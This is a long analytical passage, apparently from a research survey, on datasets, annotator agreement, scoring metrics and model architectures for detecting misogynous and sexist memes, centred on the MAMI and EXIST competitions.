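MAMI and EXIST both have a type called "objectification", and MAMI's "stereotype" is close to EXIST's "stereotyping and dominance", but the other types don't match well. The table applies the written definitions to some typical content. Annotators could decide differently in individual cases.

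| Content of the meme | MAMI | EXIST |
|---|---|---|
| Women belong in the kitchen | Stereotype | Stereotyping and dominance |
| A woman is nothing but her body | Objectification | Objectification |
| A woman is ridiculous because she is fat | Shaming | Objectification, if the joke relies on a beauty standard |
| Feminists invented the pay gap | Stereotype, if the meme counts as misogynous | Ideological and inequality |
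| A joke about rape | Violence, perhaps also objectification | Sexual violence |
| A joke about hitting a wife | Violence | Misogyny and non-sexual violence |
| Hatred of women, without a threat | No type of its own | Misogyny and non-sexual violence |
| Condemnation of any of these | Not misogynous | The category it condemns, with a judgemental intention |

MAMI's types don't separate sexual violence from other violence. Fersini and colleagues mention both physical and sexual violence under one heading when they describe violent memes that most systems missed. An unwanted sexual proposition without force has no obvious place among the four types, although EXIST has a category for it. MAMI also has no label for the author's intention, because its rule already excludes most condemnations of sexism.

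EXIST has no category for insults about women's bodies, and its last category combines hatred with violence. "I can't stand women" and a picture of a man hitting his wife can therefore get the same label, even though Meta's rules treat hatred and violence very differently.

Because of these differences, a simple table isn't enough to convert one set of labels into the other. Someone would have to look again at each meme that MAMI labels "violence" to divide them between two EXIST categories.

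Neither dataset has a label for whether a meme attacks one particular woman or women in general. HatEval, a 2019 competition on hateful tweets, did label the type of target, as Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) note in a paper on their EXIST system. Such a label would be useful for memes because some platform rules, such as Meta's on bullying, depend on the type of target.

### Sorting memes by setting

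In *What is Beneath Misogyny*, Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) sorted memes by the area of life they concern. Their dataset, WBMS, contains 2,130 memes in four settings: kitchen (1,076), leadership (534), working (321) and shopping (199). Their system can also label a meme "other" if it fits none of these, although the dataset has no such group.

Labeling memes by setting helps researchers study where misogyny appears. MAMI's "stereotype" covers both a joke that women can't run companies and a joke that they spend too much on shoes, whereas WBMS puts the first under leadership and the second under shopping. But these setting labels don't measure severity. The sandwich meme, with its threat, would get the same "kitchen" label as a mild joke about cooking. To record both the setting and the kind of harm, researchers would need two labels for each meme.

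Sorting by setting may also encourage the mistake that MAMI's organisers warned about. Kanwar and colleagues describe the memes they collected as misogynous, so a model trained on this collection alone would have no examples of harmless memes that show kitchens. It could learn to recognise a kitchen without learning when a kitchen is part of an insult. For the same reason, a test on these memes can't measure how often a detector flags harmless ones. Their own system is less exposed to the training problem because it uses a general language model, given no training examples from the dataset, to make the yes/no decision and choose the setting.

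### Memes in other languages

For many languages, researchers work only with the yes/no decision. In the 2026 CC-MMD challenge at ICMI, a conference on multimodal interaction, teams had to make a single yes/no decision about each meme in Tamil, Malayalam, Chinese and English. The organisers wanted to test whether detectors work across Indian, Chinese and Western cultures. According to *RMS@CC-MMD 2026* (Hossain, 2026), the English memes come from MAMI, the Tamil and Malayalam memes from another existing dataset, and the Chinese memes from a third.

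The proportion of misogynous memes in the training data varies widely. Hossain gives 40% for Malayalam (256 of 640 memes), 29% for Chinese (349 of 1,190) and 24% for Tamil (274 of 1,137), compared with 50% in the full MAMI collection. *M3Hop-CoT* (2024) tests a yes/no detector on MIMIC, a dataset of memes that mix Hindi and English, with 4,044 memes for training and 1,010 for testing.

A single yes/no question makes it easier to compare languages. But if a detector does worse in Tamil, the answers can't show whether it does worse on threats, on stereotypes or on everything. That would require types defined the same way in each language. "Yes" could also mean different things in different languages, because separate teams originally labelled the memes.

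### Flat and hierarchical prediction

A flat system predicts all the labels at once. For MAMI, it produces one probability for "misogynous" and one for each type of misogyny. Unless its developers add a rule to prevent it, the labels can contradict each other. For example, a meme can be labelled both "not misogynous" and "violence", which is a type of misogyny.

A hierarchical system first estimates the probability that a meme is misogynous or sexist, and then the probability of each type if it is. For example, if the system estimates a probability of 0.6 that a meme is sexist and a probability of 0.7 that it is objectifying if it is sexist, the overall probability of objectification is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical system that came first in one of the rankings for EXIST's five categories.

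During training, memes without category labels do not affect the part of the system that predicts categories. Otherwise, each harmless meme would lower the estimates for all five categories, which would then reflect whether a meme is sexist as well as in what way.

The system needs another rule to turn probabilities into definite labels. If the probability of sexism is below 0.5, the meme gets no category. Otherwise it gets every category whose conditional probability is at least 0.5. The system therefore labels the example meme as objectification, which has a conditional probability of 0.7, even though the overall probability of objectification is only 0.42. If no category reaches 0.5, the system assigns the most probable one, because every sexist meme in EXIST must have at least one category.

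These rules keep the labels consistent, but they also pass on mistakes from the first step. If a sexist meme gets a probability of 0.45, it loses all its categories, however clear they are. If a harmless photograph of a woman cooking gets 0.55, it receives at least one category, even if none seems likely. A moderator might read the resulting label "stereotyping and dominance" as the reason for the flag, but the system chose it only after deciding the picture was sexist.

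Researchers sometimes derive the yes/no decision from the types. Italiani and colleagues treated a MAMI meme as misogynous if it had any of the four types. According to Plaza and colleagues, one team in EXIST 2025 replaced the yes/no decision about tweets with a choice among seven classes. Training on seven classes gives a classifier more detailed feedback, because it has to distinguish a threat from a stereotype even when the final answer is "yes" for both.

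It is hard to tell from MAMI whether a hierarchy improves accuracy. Fersini and colleagues built five simple baseline systems to compare with the teams' entries. Sub-task A uses macro-F1 and Sub-task B uses weighted F1, so scores are comparable only within each sub-task.

| Baseline | What it used | Sub-task A | Sub-task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | 0.639 | |
| Image only | Image | 0.640 | |
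| Image and text | Both | 0.543 | |
| Flat | Both | 0.437 | 0.421 |
| Hierarchical | Text | 0.650 | 0.621 |

The hierarchical baseline beat the flat one by about 0.2 on both sub-tasks. But the flat baseline used images and text, while the hierarchical one used only text, and on the yes/no decision the text-only baseline beat the one that combined both. Some of the gap must come from how poorly these baselines combined images and text.

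Comparing each system with the yes/no baseline that used the same input is fairer. When systems also predicted the types, the flat one scored about 0.11 lower than its baseline, while the hierarchical one scored 0.01 higher than the text-only baseline. This is some evidence for the hierarchy, but one run of each 2022 baseline isn't conclusive.

Fasulo and colleagues tested a stronger form of hierarchy, in which the estimated probability of sexism also scaled down the information reaching the parts of the system that predict intention and category. On the official category ranking, this version scored between two ordinary versions that differed only in their random starting values, so the extra connection made no detectable difference. All three versions multiplied the probabilities and left unlabelled memes out of the category training, so the experiment doesn't compare hierarchical with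 flat prediction.

### How MAMI scores the two sub-tasks

Macro-F1 weights the two classes equally. This makes little difference in Sub-task A, where each class has half the memes, but it matters more in a collection like the Tamil one. A program that never flagged anything would label about 76% of the Tamil training memes correctly. Its F1 would be 0.86 for the harmless class and zero for the misogynous class, so its macro-F1 would be 0.43.

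Sub-task B uses weighted F1. The organisers calculate an F1 score for each type and average them, weighting each type by the number of test memes that have it. The four types have 997 labels in total. Stereotype and objectification each make up about 35% of the weight, and violence and shaming about 15% each.

Suppose a system has an F1 of 0.70 for stereotype and objectification but only 0.40 for shaming and violence. Its weighted F1 is 0.61, while a plain average would be 0.55. Raising the F1 for violence by 0.20 would add 0.03 to the weighted F1, while the same improvement for stereotype would add 0.07. A team competing for first place therefore has more reason to work on stereotype than on violence, although platforms are much more likely to ban threats than jokes about women belonging in the kitchen.

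Weighted F1 also ignores the structure of the labels. A system that labels a violent meme "shaming" instead makes two errors, one under each type, while a system that labels a harmless meme "shaming" makes only one. Confusing two types of misogyny can therefore lower the score more than labeling a harmless meme misogynous.

### How EXIST scores a mistake

EXIST's organisers consider it worse to confuse sexist and harmless memes than to confuse two kinds of sexism. They report F1, but point out that it penalises both mistakes equally. Their official measure is the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which Amigó and Delgado designed in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification* (2022) for categories that have subcategories and may overlap.

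ICM gives rare categories more weight. The information content of a category, IC, is −log₂ of the share of memes that belong to it or to one of its subcategories. A category that contains half the memes has an IC of 1, and one that contains a quarter has an IC of 2. The score for a meme is

ICM = 2 × IC(answer) + 2 × IC(correct label) − 3 × IC(both together).

For two different labels, the information content (IC) of both together is the sum of their ICs minus the IC of the narrowest category that contains both. "Direct" and "judgemental" are both kinds of sexist meme, so the IC of "sexist" is subtracted to avoid counting it twice. The only category that contains both "direct" and "not sexist" is memes in general, which has an IC of zero, so their ICs are simply added.

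Suppose that 30% of memes are direct, 30% are judgemental and 40% are not sexist, so 60% are sexist. The IC is 1.737 for "direct" and for "judgemental", 1.322 for "not sexist" and 0.737 for "sexist". Together, "direct" and "judgemental" have an IC of 1.737 + 1.737 − 0.737 = 2.737, while "direct" and "not sexist" have an IC of 1.737 + 1.322 = 3.059. The table shows the possible scores for a meme whose correct label is "direct".

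| Answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 × 1.737 + 2 × 1.737 − 3 × 1.737 | 1.74 |
| Judgemental | 2 × 1.737 + 2 × 1.737 − 3 × 2.737 | −1.26 |
| Not sexist | 2 × 1.322 + 2 × 1.737 − 3 × 3.059 | −3.06 |

Giving no answer would score −1.74, which is better than answering "not sexist". The penalty for confusing two labels is the same in both directions, so labelling a non-sexist meme "direct" also scores −3.06.

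EXIST also reports a normalised score from 0 to 1. A perfect system gets 1, and a system that gives no answers, or does worse than that, gets 0. This scale is easy to misread. In a yes/no task with equal numbers of sexist and harmless memes, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −2 before normalisation. Random guessing therefore averages −0.5, which normalises to 0.25. To reach a normalised score of 0.5, a system must classify two in three memes correctly.

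For the five categories, ICM compares sets of labels. Suppose 60% of memes are sexist, 30% involve stereotyping, 25% objectification and 10% sexual violence. For a meme that involves both stereotyping and objectification, a perfect answer scores 3.00. A system that finds only the stereotyping scores 0.47, one that finds both but wrongly adds sexual violence scores 0.42, and one that labels the meme "not sexist" scores −4.32. A partly correct answer can therefore still score above zero, but a mistake in the yes/no decision lowers the score sharply.

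Memes with several categories can have a large effect on the average. ICM lacks one of the six properties that Amigó and Delgado list for a good measure. A system should score higher for finding one correct category in each of several items than for finding the same number of correct categories in a single item. ICM doesn't always score systems this way because it adds up information, although counting shared parent categories only once reduces the problem.

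The order of the penalties suits research on how sexism appears online, but it is a poor guide to which posts a platform should remove. If a system labels a feminist reply "direct", a platform that removes direct sexism will delete the reply, yet this mistake scores only −1.26 in the example. Labelling a harmless meme "judgemental" scores −3.06, even though the meme would stay online.

The mismatch is larger with the proportions in EXIST's training data, where judgemental memes are the least common. By majority vote, excluding ties, 42% of memes are direct, 13% judgemental and 44% not sexist. Labelling a harmless meme "judgemental" would then score −4.10, and labelling it "direct", which could get it deleted, would score −2.41.

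## How far do annotators agree, and what is done when they do not?

MAMI and EXIST evaluate systems against labels that annotators chose by vote. The annotators often disagree, and how often depends on the question and on who answers it.

### Three votes in MAMI, six in EXIST

Fersini and colleagues recruited MAMI's annotators through crowdsourcing platforms. They showed the memes one at a time so that one meme would not affect how annotators judged another. Three people labelled each meme, and the answer that at least two of them chose became the label. Annotators also gave their gender, age range and country of birth, but the label file given to the teams omits these details.

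For EXIST, Plaza and colleagues recruited six annotators per meme through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. They chose one man and one woman from each of three age groups: 18 to 22, 23 to 45, and 46 or older. They also recorded each annotator's education, ethnicity and country of residence, and released all six answers with these details.

This design prevents a group such as young men from deciding a label alone, but it balances only gender and age. One woman over 46 also can't represent all women in that age group. Her answer to a single meme may reflect her age, her politics or a lapse of attention, and separating these requires comparing answers across many memes and many people.

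### Correcting for chance

The share of matching answers is a misleading measure of agreement, because people who answer at random also match fairly often. Two people who each flip a coin agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer about the same meme. Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

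Fersini and colleagues report a kappa of 0.5767 for MAMI's yes/no label. *From Explanation to Detection* (Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini, 2024) reports that all three annotators agreed on 65% of the training memes and on every test meme, which makes 7,500 unanimous memes out of 11,000. All three pairs of annotators agree on a unanimous meme, but only one of the three pairs agrees when the vote is 2–1, so observed agreement is (7,500 + 3,500/3) / 11,000 = 0.788. If about half of all votes were "misogynous", chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.288/0.5 = 0.576, close to the reported value.

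This nearly equals the published value, which suggests that the organisers calculated that value on the training and test memes together. The same calculation on the training memes alone gives 0.53. The organisers call the agreement moderate and the task quite simple for people, which seems generous, since one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on 35% of the training memes.

Annotators agreed less on the types of misogyny. Kappa was only 0.3373, even though the organisers gave partial credit when two annotators' choices overlapped, for example when one chose "stereotype" and the other chose "stereotype" and "violence".

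EXIST's annotators agreed even less. The EXIST values in the table come from Arcos and colleagues.

| Question | Annotators per meme | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAMI: is it misogynous? | 3 | 0.58 |
| MAMI: which types? | 3 | 0.34 |
| EXIST: is it sexist? | 6 | 0.28 |
| EXIST: direct or judgemental? | 6 | about 0.19 |
| EXIST: is it misogyny and non-sexual violence? | 6 | 0.10 |

The last value is low partly because the category is rare. If annotators chose it in 5% of their answers, two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time, mostly because neither chose it. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it depends on the few memes where at least one annotator chose the category.

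EXIST's broader definition, which includes condemnations of sexism, may explain some of the difference from MAMI. But EXIST also deliberately chose annotators who varied more in age, and they labelled a different collection of memes in two languages. Nobody has tested how much the definition matters by having the same people label the same memes under both definitions.

In both competitions, annotators agree less when a question requires more interpretation. The same is true of *IRON-Meme* (2026), a dataset of memes about social groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among its three annotators was 0.79 on a meme's viewpoint, 0.66 on the groups it concerns and 0.53 on the roles those groups play in its story.

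### What happens to ties

Six annotators labelled each EXIST meme, so their votes could tie three to three. The table shows the votes on 4,044 training memes, as reported in the French paper *Une Approche Unifiée pour la Détection du Sexisme dans les Mèmes*.

| Votes for "sexist" | Share of memes |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 14.3% |
| 5 of 6 | 19.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 16.8% |
| 3 of 6 (tie) | 15.4% |
| 2 of 6 | 13.4% |
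| 1 of 6 | 11.4% |
| 0 of 6 | 9.3% |

All six annotators agreed on fewer than one meme in four. Six people are less likely to all agree than three, but that doesn't explain the whole difference from MAMI. Three annotators picked at random from the six would have agreed on about 47% of the memes, compared with 65% in MAMI's training data.

Ties are about equally common in Spanish (15.8%) and English (15.0%). EXIST's organisers leave tied memes out of the "hard" evaluation, which compares one answer from the system with one correct label. According to Plaza and colleagues, a yes/no label needs more than three of the six votes, and an intention label needs more than two. If two annotators call a meme direct, two judgemental and two not sexist, the meme is excluded from the intention ranking.

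This leaves out of the score the memes that people find hardest to label. Moderators can't skip those memes, so a hard score probably overstates how well a system would handle everything users post. More than a third of the remaining labels rest on a 4–2 vote, which would have been a tie if one person in the majority had voted differently.

The treatment of ties also changes the share of the collection that counts as sexist. That share is 60% without the tied memes, but it would be 66% if ties counted as sexist and 50% if they counted as harmless.

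### MAMI's unanimous test set

Three annotators always produce a majority on a yes/no question, so MAMI's training data includes both unanimous and two-to-one votes. But the organisers built the test set only from memes on which all three annotators agreed, which removes disputed cases from the score even more thoroughly than EXIST does.

The classifier in *Recognizing misogynous memes* had a lower AUC on the MAMI test set than on held-back training memes, even though the annotators had agreed on the test labels. Memes that are clear to people can still mislead a classifier. Any system that flagged a harmless test meme contradicted all three annotators, so the many false positives in the competition were not memes that had divided the annotators.

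Even when three annotators agree on a label, a sizeable minority of people might disagree with it. If 70% of people would call a meme harmless and 30% would call it misogynous, three randomly chosen annotators would all call it harmless 34% of the time.

The unanimity rule may also help explain why every type of misogyny is more common in MAMI's test data than in its training data. Only annotators who considered a meme misogynous chose types for it. If a type needed two votes, both of these annotators had to pick it after a 2–1 vote, while any two of the three were enough after a unanimous vote.

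A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the test set, 70% of the misogynous memes have the label "stereotype". If annotators chose types independently, each would have chosen "stereotype" 64% of the time, and two annotators would both have chosen it for only 41% of memes. Since annotators were unanimous on 65% of the misogynous training memes, about 60% of those training memes should have the label, which is close to the actual 56%. But for objectification the calculation predicts 59% and the actual figure is 44%, so the training and test sets must also differ in some other way.

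### Experts and crowds

Gasparini and colleagues compared expert labels with crowd labels on their 800 memes. Sixty crowd workers, aged 20 to 50 and balanced by gender, each judged up to 40 memes, and each meme received three judgements. The researchers gave the workers no definition of misogyny, to record their own sense of the word.

The crowd's majority matched the experts on 93% of the memes, all but 59. Of those 59, the experts alone considered 45 misogynistic, and the crowd alone considered the other 14 misogynistic. The crowd may have missed the 45 because it knew less about misogyny than the experts or because it lacked a definition. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

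Memes that divided the experts were not shown to the crowd workers, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The three crowd workers were unanimous on only 554 of the 800 memes they saw, or 69%.

A later dataset kept the memes on which its experts disagreed. *MAMITA* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,880 Italian memes. Three experts labelled each meme using definitions adapted from MAMI, and 231 volunteers supplied between four and ten further judgements per meme. The experts' kappa was 0.749. The volunteers' Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows the number of annotators to vary, was 0.43.

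Both groups labelled a little under 60% of the memes misogynous, so the volunteers, though less consistent, were not more lenient overall. The researchers set the crowd's label for a meme to misogynous if at least half its annotators chose that label, so ties counted as misogynous.

Expert labels are also easier for models to reproduce. The better of two models the team trained reached an average F1 of 0.83 on the expert labels and 0.79 on the crowd labels. Consistent labels tend to produce higher scores whether or not they are more correct, and five experts who share a definition may all miss the cases it overlooks.

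### Who sees more misogyny?

Fersini and colleagues asked the MAMITA volunteers about themselves and looked for patterns in their judgements. Among the memes they considered misogynous, women rated the intensity at 5.07 on average and men at 4.29. Because these ratings measure how serious the misogyny seemed, they don't show that women flagged more memes.

Older volunteers were more likely to call a meme misogynous. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, the odds were 1.24 times as high for those aged 25 to 34 and 1.52 times as high for those aged 45 to 54. If the youngest group flagged half the memes, people aged 45 to 54 would have flagged about 60%. Volunteers who placed themselves higher on a ten-step ladder of social status gave slightly higher intensity ratings (correlation 0.21).

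The researchers report an extremely small probability that the gender difference arose by chance. The true probability is probably larger than they calculated, because the memes came in groups of 40 and one person's ratings resemble each other. The difference is still large enough to matter for a dataset. Annotators aged 18 to 24 would have given fewer positive labels than annotators in their fifties, and a classifier trained on the younger group's labels would have learned a more tolerant standard.

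Less evidence exists on whether an annotator's country affects their judgements. Nearly all the MAMITA volunteers were native speakers of Italian, so their answers can't show whether Italians judge memes differently from people from other countries. EXIST's organisers released each annotator's country of residence, which would allow such a comparison.

### What divides them

Some disagreement comes from the content itself. In *MISO-BR* (2026), a collection of Brazilian comments, three annotators trained with a written guide and a decision flowchart agreed unanimously on 84% of 816 comments. They tended to disagree about quoted misogyny, stereotypes used ironically, and unflattering adjectives that may or may not have been about a woman's gender. The annotators of the Spanish videos in *MuSeD* had most trouble with implicit sexism, because they couldn't tell what the creator intended. The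 feminist reply that quotes "back to the kitchen" is hard to label for several of these reasons.

Rizzi and colleagues looked for words and objects that accompany annotator disagreement in MAMI. For each one, they took the share of memes containing it on which all three annotators agreed and subtracted the share on which they didn't. Scores range from −1, if the annotators never all agreed, to 1, if they always did. All three annotators agreed on 65% of the training memes overall, so a word or object unrelated to disagreement should score about 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

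By that standard, agreement on memes picturing a woman was typical, with a score of 0.26. Of the 14 kinds of depicted things, annotators agreed least about dishwashers, where the score was zero because they disagreed on half of the memes. They agreed more than usual on memes picturing crockery (0.49) or nudity (0.46).

The lowest-scoring word was "market", at −0.64. Rizzi and colleagues connect it to the phrase "sexual marketplace", which members of some men's forums use to argue that women have too much power in dating. Critics consider the phrase demeaning, so it is a plausible source of disagreement. But the researchers included words that occurred as few as ten times, so a score of −0.64 could mean that annotators agreed on two memes out of eleven. Among a thousand words that rare, about two would score that low by chance.

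Scores for single words and objects also don't capture how the parts of a meme combine. Rizzi and colleagues show two memes with the same text but different pictures. Two of three annotators called the first misogynous, while all three called the second harmless. The team's best method for using the scores to predict which memes would divide annotators reached an average F1 of 0.55. That is barely above the 0.52 of a much larger vision-language model and not far above the score of about 0.40 from always predicting agreement.

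Rizzi and colleagues also cite a classification that attributes disagreement to careless work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Better instructions or more context can reduce the first three, but two careful people who understand a joke the same way may still disagree about whether it is offensive. A guideline can settle that only by imposing one of the two views.

### Keeping the split vote

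EXIST keeps the annotators' disagreement, an approach called learning with disagreement. A "soft label" is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If four of six called a meme sexist, its soft label is 0.67 for "sexist" and 0.33 for "not sexist", and a system should predict those shares. Tied memes stay in the soft evaluation, with a soft label of 0.50 for each answer.

The organisers score these predictions with ICM-soft, which extends the ICM measure from definite labels to shares. Under ICM-soft, the information a label carries also depends on how many memes reach a given level of agreement. Few memes have a "sexist" share of 1.0, so a prediction of 1.0 carries a lot of information. It raises the score sharply if every annotator labelled the meme sexist and lowers it sharply if some didn't.

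The table applies the formula published by Plaza and colleagues to the meme with a 4–2 vote, using the distribution of votes in EXIST's training data.

| Predicted share for "sexist" | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (matches the vote) | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | −1.2 |
| 0.33 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | −4.8 |

A confident prediction of "sexist" agrees with the majority and would be correct in the hard evaluation, but in the soft evaluation it scores almost as badly as a prediction that reverses the annotators' vote. A system tuned for one ranking can therefore do poorly in the other, and teams often submit separate answers for each. EXIST 2026 received 783 sets of hard answers and 523 sets of soft answers.

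Soft labels are also unreliable, because six votes are a small sample. If the public were evenly divided about a meme, six random people would still produce at least four votes for "sexist" 34% of the time. ICM-soft treats the 0.67 that four votes produce as exact. Soft labels also don't show who dissented. A meme gets the same label whether the two "not sexist" votes come from young men or older women, although EXIST's individual records preserve the difference.

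### Eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals

Arcos and colleagues tried to avoid relying on conflicting opinions by measuring people's physical responses to memes. Their 16 participants, balanced by gender and in their twenties and thirties, viewed the 3,984 EXIST training memes between them, with at least two people seeing each one. Eight wore eye-tracking glasses, and the other eight wore a 16-electrode headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). A smartwatch measured everyone's heart rate. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes and covered 100 to 170 memes. After each meme, participants answered control questions to check that they had understood it.

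The researchers then gave these recordings to a classifier, along with the meme's text and a vision-language model's description of the meme. Without the recordings, the classifier's AUC for the yes/no decision was 0.768. Adding EEG raised it to 0.783, and adding eye and heart data as well raised it to 0.794. The AUC for the author's intention rose from 0.628 to 0.655, and the AUC for the categories rose only from 0.782 to 0.784.

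Arcos and colleagues report that the yes/no improvement is statistically significant, but the gain of 0.026 is small, not much larger than the variation of 0.016 to 0.019 they give for the two results. They also emphasise a 26% improvement in F1 for "misogyny and non-sexual violence", from 0.259 to 0.327. That category is so rare, however, that a few memes can shift its score considerably.

The signals contain some information about the labels. A classifier using only EEG reached an AUC of 0.717, about the same as one using only the text (0.704). The researchers found no significant effect on heart rate. It is less clear what the signals respond to, because the researchers did not control for how complicated the memes were, and longer text or a busier picture would also change how people's eyes and brains respond. Some of the EEG differences could also be due to chance. With 16 electrodes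 and five frequency bands, there are 80 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance without a correction.

The paper describes physiological responses as an objective signal of perception. Brain recordings are objective in that people don't choose their responses, but the classifier learned to interpret the recordings from the annotators' majority votes. The recordings can therefore help predict how a vote went, but they can't show that the majority was wrong or determine whether a tied meme is really sexist.

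The classifier would also be hard to use in practice because it needs recordings of people looking at each meme it classifies. A platform would have to show every new post to people wearing sensors, when it could instead ask them whether the post is sexist. Arcos and colleagues don't compare the recordings with two extra votes per meme, the natural test of whether the equipment adds anything.

The EXIST organisers released the recordings to all teams in 2026. The viewers also filled in questionnaires about their social media use, thinking style and mood, which may help researchers study why people react differently. With so few viewers, general patterns will be hard to distinguish from individual habits.

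### One label or several?

The best argument for a single label is that moderation ends in a decision to keep or remove a post. A user whose post is removed deserves a reason based on a rule, not on how many annotators disliked it. Some of the disagreement is also error, which a majority vote removes but a soft label keeps. The high agreement among MAMITA's experts suggests that people who share a definition can apply it fairly consistently.

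By contrast, Plaza and colleagues call the idea of one clear interpretation "a convenient idealization", especially for sexism. Majority voting gives a meme the same label whether the vote is 4–2 or 6–0. If women or older people consistently see something that others miss, they can be outvoted whenever they are a minority, and the resulting classifier will reproduce the majority's view without any sign that it was disputed.

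A platform can use the votes to decide what to do with a meme. It could remove memes that at least five of six people would call sexist and also consider direct, leave up those that at most one would call sexist, and send the rest to a human reviewer. In EXIST's training data, 46% of memes fall in the middle group, with two to four votes for "sexist". That would be far too many for a large platform to review, but the share among ordinary posts is probably much lower, because the organisers searched for memes using terms linked to sexism.

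Researchers can use EXIST's released votes to test different vote thresholds. They can't do this with MAMI's label file, which records the same 1 or 0 whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

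## How do detectors work, and how well do they score?

A detector converts a meme's caption and picture into numbers, combines them and uses the result to classify the meme. Detectors differ in how they combine the caption and picture, and in how much their underlying models had learned before training on labelled memes.

### One meme, step by step

Suppose a system has to classify a meme of a woman driving, with the caption "Lost? The kitchen is back that way."

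A detector first needs the caption as text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the letters in the picture into words. The MAMI and EXIST organisers supply this text, so competing teams can skip the step. A platform has to extract the text itself, and small errors matter. If the software read "kitchen" as "kitten", the text would no longer contain the joke.

A language model then converts the text into numbers. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that several EXIST teams have used, splits the caption into words and parts of words and gives each one a list of numbers. Its layers adjust each list according to the surrounding words, so "back" gets different numbers in "back that way" and "back pain". The base version represents the whole caption as one list of 768 numbers, called an embedding.

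An image encoder produces an embedding of the picture. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on web images and their captions so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The picture of the car should therefore get an embedding close to that of "a woman driving". Italiani and colleagues' detector for MAMI and EXIST, MEMEWEAVER, gives CLIP's image encoder the whole meme, including the overlaid text, so the words can also influence the image embedding.

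Next, the system fuses the two embeddings. The simplest method, concatenation, joins the lists end to end. A final layer converts the result into a probability, and the system flags the meme if that probability is above a threshold. Italiani and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.657 for MAMI and 0.434 for EXIST because these gave the best F1 on held-back memes. Their EXIST detector would therefore flag a meme with a probability of 0.5, but their MAMI detector would not.

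### Why the method of fusion matters

Plaza and colleagues use "early fusion" for systems that merge text and image embeddings before classification and "late fusion" for systems that combine the outputs of separate text and image classifiers. Other researchers use the terms differently. Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026), for example, call their EXIST system late fusion although it joins embeddings before classifying. These labels matter less than whether a system can respond to a combination of caption and picture when neither is suspicious alone.

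Four invented memes, made from two captions and two pictures, show the difficulty.

| Caption | Woman in a racing car | Woman at a kitchen sink |
|---|---|---|
| "Where she belongs" | Harmless | Misogynous |
| "Get her out of there" | Misogynous | Harmless |

A system that adds a text score to an image score can't correctly classify all four memes made from two captions and two pictures if each caption and each picture appears in one misogynous meme and one harmless one. The two misogynous scores add up to the same total as the two harmless scores, so no threshold can have both misogynous memes above it and both harmless ones below it. A single linear layer on top of concatenated embeddings has the same limitation, because it also adds a text part to an image part.

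Multiplication removes the limitation. If "Where she belongs" and the sink each get +1, and "Get her out of there" and the racing car each get −1, the product is +1 for both misogynous memes and −1 for both harmless ones. One of the fusion methods in MEMEWEAVER multiplies each number in a transformed text embedding by the matching number in a transformed image embedding. Joint encoders such as VisualBERT go further by processing the words and parts of the picture in the same layers, so each can affect the other from the start.

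These more flexible methods don't always score higher. On MAMI, Italiani and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 77.4 out of 100 with multiplication and 73.5 with concatenation. On EXIST, concatenation scored slightly higher (71.6 against 70.5), but with only 405 test memes that difference could easily be chance. When Chaviaras and colleagues replaced their concatenated features with ViLT, a joint encoder, their soft score for the yes/no decision fell from −0.47 to −0.71.

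This may be because EXIST has fewer than 4,000 training memes, which is not many for learning how captions and pictures interact. Neither collection deliberately includes sets like the four memes above, so a system that can't handle them loses few points.

### Turning the picture into words

Another approach is to describe the picture in words and give the description to a language model along with the meme's caption. In 2023, Rizzi and colleagues used tags listing the kinds of things detected in the picture. Later systems use full sentences from a captioning model such as BLIP. For the example meme, "a woman driving a car" contains all the information a language model needs to interpret the joke. But a captioning model might describe a photograph of a beaten woman as "a woman looking at the camera", and the language model would then have no information about her bruises.

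More detailed descriptions help. *ArcosGPT at EXIST 2025* (Arcos, 2025) added BLIP captions to the memes' text. According to Plaza and colleagues, including a description by OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the score by a further 8.2 points, although the team's best system combined a text encoder with an image encoder. Chaviaras and colleagues found that BLIP captions added almost nothing to a system that already had CLIP's image embeddings, since removing the captions changed the soft score only from −0.473 to −0.476.

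Some systems use a language model to interpret the meme as well as describe it. *M3Hop-CoT* (2024) prompted a language model in three steps, about the meme's emotions, target and cultural context, and passed the answers to a classifier. The scripted steps compensated for earlier models' limited ability to reason through a joke without guidance. Many newer chat models produce intermediate reasoning without a script.

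Chaviaras and colleagues used a simpler version in 2026. They gave a small language model the caption and a BLIP description, then asked it yes/no questions, such as whether the meme contained a stereotype or objectified women. They added the answers to their classifier as extra features. Three questions about stereotyping, objectification and misogyny worked better than ten questions covering all of EXIST's labels. In development, the three answers improved the soft score from −0.473 to −0.448.

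The benefit mostly disappeared on the official test memes. The normalised soft score was 0.426 with the three answers and 0.424 without them, and in the hard evaluation the version without them scored slightly higher (0.531 against 0.526). Differences this small don't show that the questions help, although Chaviaras and colleagues interpret the official results as support for them.

### Does the caption or the picture matter more?

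Rizzi and colleagues measured how much the text and the picture each contribute on the MAMI test set. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.73 with the text alone, 0.65 with the image tags alone and 0.79 with both. This means that, given one misogynous and one harmless meme, it ranked them wrongly 27% of the time with the text alone and 21% of the time with both.

On EXIST, the model-written descriptions that Arcos and colleagues added to the text raised the AUC by about the same amount, 0.064.

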